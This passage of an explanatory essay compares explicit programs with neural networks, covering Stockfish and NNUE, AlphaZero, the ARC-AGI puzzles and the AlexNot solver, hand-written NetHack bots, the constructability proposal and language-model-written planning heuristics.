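A lead of 780 points gives an expected score of 98.9%, so version 1.0 would score on average about one point in a hundred games against version 10.

Much of the credit goes to the way Stockfish's developers test their ideas. Since 2013, a system called Fishtest has played each proposed change against the current version on volunteers' computers until the results are clear enough to accept or reject it. This can take tens of thousands of games, because most improvements are tiny. A gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.3%, which no expert could notice by watching. Developers also test shorter versions of the code and keep them if they play about as well, which helps to explain the steady line count.

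XCON's maintainers had no comparable test, so they had to predict how a new rule would affect thousands of others. Fishtest tests the whole program at once, using chess games whose results are undisputed. Few other fields have a test that is so objective and easy to run.

Fishtest also makes Stockfish less purely hand-coded. People thought up the features and shortcuts, but automatic tuning set some of the weights, and developers chose which ideas to keep based on game results. This is Newell and Simon's generate-and-test method applied to the engine itself, with people generating the ideas.

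There is no good breakdown of how much search, evaluation, tuning and hardware each contributed to the 780 points. Faster processors probably explain little of the gain, because rating lists usually correct for them. CCRL (2025), for example, scales thinking time to match one fixed processor, though newer versions may have run on more cores. Comparison with Deep Blue also suggests that better software mattered. In 2017, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second on a large machine, about a third of Deep Blue's speed, but was already far stronger than any human. The effects of search and evaluation are harder to separate, because a more reliable evaluation also makes it safer to skip parts of the tree.

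### AlphaZero

In December 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs v, the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and a probability p for each move. AlphaZero also replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree. Favour moves that have a high probability from the network, have led to good scores so far and haven't had many visits.
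2. On reaching a new position, run the network to get v and p.
3. Add v to the running average of every position on the way back up.
4. After many rounds, play the move with the most visits.

During training, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, with 800 rounds of search per move and some randomness in the choice of moves. Gradient descent adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

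(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, and π is the share of visits that each move received. The first term penalises bad forecasts. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term pulls p towards π. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 70% of its visits on it, training raises that probability, so the network gradually learns to predict what a search would find. The last term keeps the weights small.

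AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and overtook Stockfish after four. It also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same procedure, but each game needed its own network. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

AlphaZero won its first match against Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected that both programs had exactly one minute per move. Players normally get a fixed amount of time for the whole game, as The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) explained, and Stockfish's developers had worked hard on how the engine decides when to use more of it. He also objected that the Stockfish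 version was a year old and used far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Others complained about the memory in which Stockfish stores positions it has already searched. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that the engine would overwrite all of this memory about once a second.

DeepMind answered most of these complaints a year later with a much longer match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Stockfish's memory settings.

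| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's processors | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |

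AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 Elo to about 50, perhaps partly because long games between strong engines tend to end in draws. But it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it beat the standard version using a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These results largely answer the complaints about settings. The hardware was still hard to compare, since Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero depended on them. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, so its judgement of each position must have been much better.

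Even so, hand-written evaluation remained competitive for two more years. Volunteers used AlphaZero's method to build an open engine, Leela Chess Zero, which became Stockfish's main rival in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). According to the list of finals in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish beat Leela by 10 wins to 9 in early 2019. Leela won two of the next three finals. Then, in July 2020, a version of Stockfish that still had no neural network beat Leela by 23 wins to 16. Stockfish evaluated positions more crudely than Leela but searched far more of them, which made the two engines about equally strong.

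### NNUE: a network that fits inside alpha-beta

Silver and colleagues had given two reasons to doubt that neural networks would work well with alpha-beta search. The first was that earlier engines combining the two had lost to engines with faster, hand-written evaluation functions. The second was that networks sometimes make large errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out, but alpha-beta picks out extreme scores, which are the most likely to be wrong.

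Yu Nasu, a shogi programmer, got around the speed problem in 2018 with NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network". In the version that Stockfish first adopted, each input stands for a combination such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e5". The input is 1 if this is true and 0 if it isn't. There are 41,024 inputs for each king, but at most 30 of them can be 1 at any time, because there are at most 30 pieces on the board besides the two kings.

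Each input has a list of 256 weights, and the first layer of the network adds up the lists for all the inputs that are 1. Doing this from scratch takes up to 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each king. But if the knight moves from e5 to c4, only two inputs change, so the engine can correct the old total h instead:

new h = old h − weights for the knight on e5 + weights for the knight on c4

That takes 512 operations. A king's move changes every combination involving that king, so the engine has to redo half of the layer. The later layers are small enough to recalculate every time. The network skips only the sums that haven't changed, although *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, a popular account, suggests that it ignores the less important parts of the board.

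Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020 and kept the alpha-beta search. The new evaluation ran on ordinary processors but was much slower than the old one. Lichess, a chess website, found that Stockfish examined about 2.25 million positions with NNUE in the time it had previously taken to examine 4 million. The better judgement far outweighed the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 very fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo. With eight threads and twice as much time, the gain was 89. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the next release was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, but that figure includes other improvements.

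The first networks learned to predict the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. That search probably relied mostly on the hand-written evaluation, which would mean that the old function helped to train its replacement. By version 14, in 2021, the training data also included billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, according to the Stockfish release notes.

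For almost three years Stockfish kept both evaluations. It used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster hand-written function when one side was far ahead. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this mixture initially gained about 20 Elo. By 2023 the gain had shrunk to about 2. In their note on the removal, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called the old function "probably the best of its class" but said it was no longer important to the engine's strength and made up about a quarter of the code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, Stockfish lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo without it, and the developers thought the simpler program justified the loss.

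Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in July 2023. They had done so by the 13th, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of the leftover code on that date. The first release without the hand-written evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

Some users regretted the loss of readable chess concepts. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one contributor objected that the old evaluation function had always played like a computer. Another replied that its terms corresponded to the positional principles of Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. Both could be right, since a program with readable parts can still play moves that no person would think of.

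### The strongest engines of 2026

Stockfish won the TCEC final in April 2026, its twelfth title in a row, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with a small network, as does Torch, another top engine. On CCRL's November 2025 list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, Torch had 4090 points, Stockfish 4081 and Reckless 4077, a tie given the margins of error. Leela, the engine closest to AlphaZero's design, missed the 2026 TCEC final after years as runner-up.

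People still write and refine Stockfish's search and choose what its network takes as input. Version 18, released in January 2026, added inputs for which pieces are under threat, which made evaluations more accurate, according to the release notes. Version 19, released in September, added inputs for pairs of pawns. According to that version's notes, training on hundreds of billions of positions determines how much each input counts. Samuel's checkers program divided the work in much the same way in the 1950s.

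The search was easier to keep hand-written. Minimax and alpha-beta are exact methods that take few lines of code, and developers can use Fishtest to check whether a shortcut helps. An engine also chooses what to search next millions of times a second, so running a large network for each choice would take a lot of computation. Leela's results show that learned guidance for the search clearly works, but it slows the engine down, and so far its benefits haven't made up for the lost speed well enough to beat Stockfish consistently.

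### Could hand-written evaluation have gone further?

Some people argue, probably correctly, that hand-written evaluation failed only in competition with neural networks and would have kept improving without them. It was still good enough to beat Leela in July 2020, but its developers froze it soon afterwards, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off.

From version 1.0 in 2008 to version 10 in 2018, Stockfish gained an average of 78 Elo a year from search, evaluation and tuning together. Replacing only the hand-written evaluation with a neural network (NNUE) added about 90 at once, even though it nearly halved the engine's speed. That is a little over a year's progress at the old rate, though ratings from different kinds of test aren't strictly comparable. Developers working by hand might have matched the first NNUE after a few years, but the networks would have improved in the meantime.

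A weighted sum also has trouble with combinations. A knight's value depends on the pawns around it and on where the kings are, and a weighted sum can't represent this unless someone adds a feature for each combination. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. The first layer of the original NNUE had more than 10 million weights, too many for any group of experts to set one by one.

Shogi programmers had already gone further with explicit features. Silver and colleagues describe an evaluation function with a million of them. Kaneko and Hoki set the weights by training the function to choose the moves that human experts had played, and their work became part of Bonanza, the engine that won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship. Anyone could have looked up the weight of a single feature, but there were so many that only a learning procedure could have set them all.

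## Grid puzzles and NetHack: where small explicit programs are faster and easier to design

The shogi evaluation function with a million features was explicit in form, but nobody could have read it all. Explicit programs have clearer advantages when they are small enough for one person to understand. Such programs run fast, give exact answers and need few or no examples, and a programmer can read, test and change one part without changing the rest.

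Arithmetic shows the first two advantages. A processor adds two whole numbers in about a billionth of a second and gets the sum right every time. A language model with ten billion weights does roughly twenty billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it produces, and it can still get a long sum wrong.

Planetary motion shows how little data a program needs when its author knows the right law. If we ignore the pull of other planets, six numbers determine an orbit around the sun. Each sighting from Earth supplies two angles, so three sightings are in principle enough. In 1801 astronomers followed the newly discovered Ceres for about six weeks before losing it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit from three of their observations, and astronomers found it again close to where he had predicted. A general-purpose network learning the path from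 dates and positions would probably need thousands of observations, and it would have little basis for predicting the path during the months when nobody could see Ceres.

But the program is efficient because it uses a law that somebody had to find first. Johannes Kepler spent years working out from another astronomer's decades of records that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Explicit programs face a harder test when they have to find the rule themselves from a handful of examples.

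### The ARC puzzles

The researcher François Chollet published such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", that follow a hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same and different. Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the format is awkward for both kinds of AI. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and a few examples are far too little data for ordinary training. People take a median of 2.3 minutes per puzzle.

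The early solvers used program synthesis. Programmers wrote a library of grid operations, such as "rotate" and "crop", and the computer tried chains of them until one turned every "before" grid into its "after" grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) reports that the best entry in a Kaggle competition solved about 20% of the puzzles this way. The drawback is that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. A library of 100 operations gives 10 billion chains of five steps.

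A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Its designers removed or changed puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute force, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. The average person scores 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. The ARC Prize, a yearly competition on Kaggle, uses the "semi-private" set for its live leaderboard and the private set to determine the winners. A score on the public set is weaker evidence than a score on the other two, because developers can study the public puzzles and write code that suits them, even unintentionally.

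### How AlexNot finds a rule

Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot to find out how far a solver could get on ARC-AGI-2 with no neural network at all. (The name presumably plays on AlexNet, the usual name for the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.) AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples. A good rule is a short way of writing down the "after" grids, given the "before" grids, so the quantity to minimise is

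length of the program + length of whatever the program fails to explain

This is the minimum description length principle, with both lengths measured in bits. Puzzle 94133066 from ARC-AGI-1 illustrates it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes the puzzle's rule. Each "before" grid contains a framed pattern with isolated coloured cells scattered around it. The "after" grid contains only the pattern, rotated or reflected to match the scattered cells. The pattern has eight possible orientations, and the puzzle gives three examples.

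Suppose each "after" grid has 36 cells. With ten possible colours, one cell takes about 3.3 bits to write down, so a whole grid takes about 120. A search might compare these four candidates (the grid size and program lengths are invented):

| Candidate | Program | Left unexplained | Total | Total if unexplained bits count 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, just write out the three answers | 0 | 360 | 360 | 36,000 |
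| Cut out the pattern and always give it a quarter turn (right for one example) | 40 | 240 | 280 | 24,040 |
| Cut out the pattern and note separately which orientation each example uses | 40 | 9 | 49 | 940 |
| Cut out the pattern, try all eight orientations and keep the one that agrees with the scattered cells | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The quarter turn is a tempting mistake because it is much simpler than the correct rule. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, fixing a single orientation eliminates fourteen lines of the correct program, and the results suggest that people often settle on a rule simpler than the correct one.

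The third candidate has the lowest plain total, but it is useless because it has no note for the test grid. Choosing one of eight orientations takes three bits, so nine bits of notes are enough to rebuild the three examples. The correct program is 30 bits longer, and with only three examples it doesn't save that many bits in notes. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a related solver, deals with this by multiplying the number of bits counted for the data, typically by 100, as if there were many more examples of the same kind. The correct program then has the lowest total by a wide margin. If the multiplier is too large, the search starts to favour programs that are too complicated.

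In plain words, the winning program is short enough to check by eye:

```
pattern = contents of the frame
for each of the 8 orientations of pattern:
    if it agrees with the scattered cells:
        return it
```

AlexNot finds its programs by evolutionary search. This kind of search keeps a collection of candidate programs, changes them (such as by adding a step or swapping one operation for another), scores the results and continues with the best. It can therefore build on partly correct programs, which a search that only goes through a list of chains can't do.

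The search also needs hints about which changes to try, which AlexNot gets from hand-written pattern detectors based on the same basic ideas as the puzzles. For puzzle 94133066, a detector might find that every "after" grid is the same size as the framed area, which makes cropping worth trying early. MADIL's Monocolor pattern checks whether a grid uses a single colour and, if so, splits it into the colour and the shape. If hints like these cut the plausible operations at each step from 100 to 10, the number of five-step chains falls from 10 billion to 100,000.

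People wrote AlexNot's detectors and scoring method, but not the individual rules. It is therefore a hand-written program that automatically produces other explicit programs, by the classification in the first section. It returns several candidate programs with approximate probabilities, which is useful because the test allows two guesses per puzzle.

Other solvers have used the compression principle with less success. Ferré's first attempt solved 29 of 400 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with 30 seconds for each. Ferré's later *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) described grids as objects, which made the programs more like the instructions people write for each other. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applied the principle to a neural network's weights instead of a program. Its system, CompressARC, trains a small network on the puzzle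 it is solving and counts the bits needed to store the network, so gradient descent does the search. CompressARC scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### What the 5,000-fold saving is measured against

AlexNot solves 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public set of ARC-AGI-2, a score of 13.33%. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035, so all 120 cost less than half a cent.

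Case and Danger call AlexNot's result on par with the top three entries of 2025 and more than 5,000 times cheaper. Those entries scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, and ARC Prize gives their cost as $0.20 per puzzle. Dividing that by AlexNot's $0.000035 gives about 5,700, which is probably the source of the cost claim. The accuracy comparison is generous to AlexNot, which beat only the third-placed entry. The 2025 scores also come from the private set, which no competitor could see.

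The saving also depends on the price of a processor. AlexNot's figure works out at about 0.4 cents per processor-hour, which a budget hosting company might charge. At 4 cents, a more typical price from the big cloud providers, AlexNot would still be about 600 times cheaper. But some networks are cheap too. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on one graphics card in an hour and a half. If the 67 cents covers all 400 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, that is about $0.0017 per puzzle, or roughly 50 times AlexNot's cost. The same network got 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score, so AlexNot was a good design for a very small budget.

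AlexNot can get through the 240 semi-private and private puzzles in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware, which leaves nearly all of the time allowance for a second solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC scored 27.64% on the 2025 leaderboard (its 24.0% is from the private set and isn't comparable), so adding AlexNot probably gained about four percentage points. Even a gain this modest means AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC missed.

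Larger neural systems have since far outscored both. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. By that December, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public set using GPT-5.2, at just under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, but four teams still passed 85% on the private set, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

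| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Test set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard | |
| Network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Kaggle leaderboard | |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public | Under $8 |
| Frieder's coding agents | 87.22% | Kaggle leaderboard | |
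| Yi-Chia Chen, 2026 winner | 91.25% | Private | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own test, probably semi-private | |

One of the strongest entries still produced explicit programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs for a puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. The system ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards. NVARC had about the same allowance in 2025, so the cost per puzzle was probably similar, at roughly 20 cents, while the score rose from 24% to 87%. The programs do the same job as AlexNot's, but a network with 176 billion weights proposes them, whereas AlexNot relies on random changes and a set of hand-written hints.

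AlexNot could still be useful as a first pass for someone with millions of similar puzzles to solve, with a language model handling the rest. This would depend on recognising which of AlexNot's answers are right. It is a good sign if a program reproduces every example, but the quarter-turn rule could do that and still be wrong if all the examples happened to need a quarter turn.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for hybrids, not a reason to return to purely symbolic AI. They also present it as evidence that symbolic reasoning can cope with unfamiliar problems while remaining readable. Its 13% score on ARC-AGI-2 supports this claim, since the benchmark's designers had tried to make brute force useless. They also adapted the method into AlexNot-ODE, which looks for equations instead of grid programs. It rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences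 and business from short, noisy series of measurements. This is closer to Kepler's problem than to Gauss's, though someone still has to choose which mathematical operations the search can use.

### NetHack: hand-written bots against learned ones

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a game in which the player takes a hero down through about 50 dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and then "ascends" with it. The dungeon is different every time, there are hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and a player whose hero dies has to start again. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of moves. Almost nobody has to discover the rules from scratch, because players have been writing them down for decades, and even experienced players look things up on the game's wiki.

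*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which entrants could either train a network or write a bot by hand. The organisers ran each finalist's submissions for 4,096 games apiece, with heroes of every role, and ranked the bots by number of wins and then by median score. No bot came close to winning a game, so median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places, and the best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry.

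Even that neural entry, from a team called RAPH, was largely hand-written. Fixed rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a neural network took over only in fights. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than a factor of four, probably because it leaves out hybrids like RAPH's.

AutoAscend has two main parts. One reads the screen and records the monsters, the hero's belongings and the dungeon, including levels the hero has left. The other chooses among "strategies", each a piece of code for one kind of behaviour. A strategy can interrupt another, so exploration stops when a monster appears, and fighting stops when the hero needs emergency healing. In a fight, the bot scores 34 possible actions and takes the best. The hero can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth"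 on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters.

Its rules for food made a large difference, especially for heroes who are poor fighters:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the hero is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

Anyone who knows the game can check these rules. If 500 turns seems too cautious, a programmer can change that one number and run a few thousand games to see whether the scores go up, much as Stockfish's developers do.

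A network that learns by trial and error has a much harder time with the third rule. The gods feed a starving hero who prays, but they get angry if the hero prays too often. The network therefore has to connect a death with a prayer hundreds of moves earlier, when almost everything in between was irrelevant. Hambro and colleagues identify this as one of the main reasons the learned bots lost. Another is that the bots seldom discovered long-range plans, because the game has 113 possible keystrokes and rarely gives a reward. A programmer can instead write a routine called "Find Minetown". There was also no obvious way to give a network the contents of the wiki.

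More computation didn't make up for this. Kakao Brain's fully neural entry used separate networks for five of the harder roles and another for the rest. The team trained each network for 10 billion steps, on hardware that included 16 graphics cards. AutoAscend needed no training. The top hand-written bots did run to thousands of lines, so they were small compared with a language model but not with the four-line puzzle program.

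The contest is good evidence that hand-coding was the quicker way to build a mediocre NetHack player. A score of 5,300 is only just above what the game's community considers a beginner's score, while the average winning human game scores 6.98 million. The scoring also rewarded several teams for keeping weak heroes near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are easier, and this probably contributed to the large number that starved. AutoAscend's developers saw "huge potential" in replacing their hand-written scores for combat actions with a learned model. Stockfish had adopted the same division of labour a year before.

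Learned agents have improved since, partly by imitating AutoAscend, the hand-written winner. Piterbarg and colleagues made AutoAscend record which strategy it was using at each moment, then trained networks on the recordings. The strategy labels improved the networks' play, and the best agent beat earlier fully neural ones by 25% when it could also practise in the game. It still scored lower than AutoAscend, and they found that larger networks and more data would not be enough to close the gap. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues doubled the best neural score for the human Monk, one of the easier characters, to more than 10,000, mainly by preventing a network from forgetting what it had learned from recorded games.

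Language models can read the NetHack wiki, which removes one of the obstacles of 2021, but this didn't help much at first. On BALROG, a 2024 set of games for testing language models, the best model made less than 2% progress through NetHack on average. Models of that time also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, where scores have since risen from 3% to over 95%, so the BALROG result is a poor guide to how well current models would play.

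## Explicit programs written by AI: the constructability proposal and coding agents

People wrote AutoAscend's thousands of lines of code, and their time limited how many situations the bot could handle. Language models can now write a useful function for a few cents, which largely removes the labour cost that Beren blames for GOFAI's failure.

### The constructability proposal

In *Constructability*, their 2024 proposal, Segerie and Gédéon suggested that language models could write an entire AI system in plain code. Training would give way to a cycle much like ordinary software development:

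1. Start with a simple program, which a language model may have written.
2. Run it and find something it does badly.
3. Have a language model write a small change to the code that fixes the problem. Programmers call a change submitted for approval a "pull request".
4. Test the change and have language models review it. If it passes, add it to the program.

Where plain code proves too hard, they would allow small neural networks, each with one narrow job.

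Proponents of constructability claim that explicit programs written by AI would have four advantages over large trained networks. People could read the code and see what the system was aiming at. They could also edit it. If a program that scores job applications marked women down, for example, someone could find and delete the part responsible without retraining anything. Reviewers could test each module separately. And the version history would show when and why any behaviour entered the program.

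The model that writes the code would be a powerful neural network, which nobody could guarantee to be safe. Segerie and Gédéon would therefore keep it locked in a laboratory and release only the audited code. This plan would require an international agreement. They consider their case for its safety weaker than their case for its feasibility.

The feasibility case starts with an estimate of how much code a mind might need. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. AI could supply the labour. Segerie and Gédéon put Google's entire codebase at about 600,000 person-years of work, and they cite a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million person-years.

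The estimate of one concept a minute is generous, since it includes time spent asleep. The estimate of ten lines per concept is much more doubtful. Nobody knows how many lines "cat" would take, though "triangle" may need only one. By 2022 Cyc had 30 million assertions, equivalent to three for each of these 10 million concepts, and it still couldn't learn by reading.

Segerie and Gédéon say the plan depends on an unanswered question they call "non-connectionism scalability", which is whether general, human-like ability requires large networks of connected units or could be achieved by something more modular. A plain program that beat AlphaZero at Go, or matched even an early language model such as GPT-2, would be strong evidence for modularity. They take some encouragement from Stockfish, and from researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.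 But a grandmaster can learn a concept that nobody knows how to code, as experts' trouble listing their own rules had already shown.

### The flower recogniser

Segerie and Gédéon tested the idea on one ImageNet category, which consists mostly of daisies. They divided the flower into parts, trained a tiny network to recognise each part, and used more tiny networks to combine the outputs.

| Component | Weights | Accuracy |
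|---|---|---|
| Petal | 960 | about 90% |
| Disk (the centre of the flower) | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network trained on the whole task | about 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test pictures belonged to the category, so guessing would have scored 50%. The modular recogniser made three times as many errors as the ordinary network, although its parts had almost four times as many weights in total.

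The modular design did make the system easier to inspect and repair. Segerie and Gédéon show a picture where the petal detector is right and the disk detector is wrong, so a programmer would know which one to fix. They could also replace the petal detector with another, trained separately on slightly different data, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. In an ordinary network, replacing a few weights with those from another network would usually ruin the result.

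But this tested modularity rather than plain code, because every component that looked at pixels was a neural network. Segment Anything, itself a large neural network, had cut the photographs into pieces. People then sorted the pieces into petals, leaves and so on, because the language models of the time were too unreliable. In a related trial, a language model wrote a description of how the objects in an image category fit together and revised it for each new picture. The description grew in proportion to the number of pictures. Segerie and Gédéon thought regular clean-ups could probably control this growth, as clean-ups had once controlled R1's rules, but the growth looks a lot like the endless tail of special cases.

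Language models have since become much better at coding and interpreting pictures, so a repeat would probably go better. But the clearest results since 2024 come from a less ambitious use of the same idea, in which AI writes one component of a system whose other parts are already explicit.

### Planning with AI-written Python

Classical planning is one of GOFAI's oldest fields. A planner receives the starting situation, the goal and a list of actions whose effects are certain, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It searches using a heuristic function, which estimates how many actions remain, similar to a chess engine's evaluation function. Experts have spent decades designing these functions.

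In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write the heuristics instead. For each of eight kinds of task, or "domains", they gave a model the formal description, two sample tasks and some example code, and asked 25 times for a heuristic function in Python. They ran all 25 on training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and tried it on 90 new tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the training tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

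The winning Blocksworld function adds 1 for each block in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. If the only misplaced block has two others on top, the estimate is 5. Lifting off the top one reduces it to 3, so the search tends to uncover the blocks that must be moved.

| Origin of the heuristic function | Tasks solved, out of 720 | Leaving out Blocksworld and Spanner, out of 540 |
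|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose function by experts | 324 | 250 |
| Best method that learns from each domain's training tasks | 371 | 226 |
| Python written by the language model DeepSeek R1 | 373 | 237 |

The AI-written functions beat the experts' functions overall because of two domains, Blocksworld and Spanner (in which a worker collects spanners on the way to tighten some nuts). Both have simple strategies that solve any task quickly, and such domains suit short programs best. However, the experts' functions had the advantage of running in a fast C++ planner. One of them, FF, solved 295 tasks in C++ but only 243 in the Python planner that the AI-written functions used. With equally fast software, DeepSeek's functions might have led in the other six domains as well.

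All the experiments cost about $7. DeepSeek R1's functions cost about three cents each, so a million of them would cost about $31,000. By the earlier estimate for rare cases, writing a million rules by hand would take 500 years of expert labour. The saving is large, but it applies to writing functions for tasks that already have a formal description and an automatic test, and most rare cases in the real world have neither.

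A bad heuristic function can slow the planner down but can't lead it to produce an invalid plan, because the planner uses only legal actions and checks that the goal has been reached.

### Repairing a function with counterexamples

A year later, the same three researchers found a more efficient method. Their earlier approach of generating 25 functions and keeping the best showed which functions failed, but not why. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) instead asked for a function that makes search unnecessary. In every situation the planner can reach by lowering the function's estimate, some action must lower it further. The planner can then reach the goal by repeatedly taking such an action, which is called hill climbing.

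A checker tests each candidate on small tasks and stops at the first situation where no action lowers the estimate. The language model receives that situation, with all the numbers, and writes a new version.

One Blocksworld failure shows how this helps. Block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The first function counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. It subtracted 1 when the arm was holding a block, but added 2 if something covered the place where that block had to go. Lifting either block therefore raised the estimate to 5, and the planner got stuck. The repaired function detects at the start that each block is in the other's way and adds the 2 then, so the estimate begins at 6. Lifting a block reduces it to 5, and the planner can proceed.

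The method needed 3.4 candidates per domain on average, and checking them took about 11 minutes, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method. Hill climbing with the repaired functions solved 623 of 900 test tasks in ten domains. The earlier method solved 573 with the same language model and a full search, and FF solved 298. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck once, and all the other failures were runs that ran out of time.

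McDermott had built R1 in much the same way, by showing its mistakes to experts and asking what was wrong. Here a checker finds the mistakes and a language model supplies the corrections, so the cycle takes minutes instead of weeks. But this method works only if someone can state a property that a computer can check. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that without such a property, their method falls back on comparing scores.

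In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) took on the harder problem of creating a single function for all domains. They started from a function that gives almost no guidance and had language models rewrite it over 320 rounds, keeping a varied collection of good versions. Each run cost between $16 and $33. The best function solved 368 of 720 tasks in new domains, while the best of 19 existing functions solved 352.

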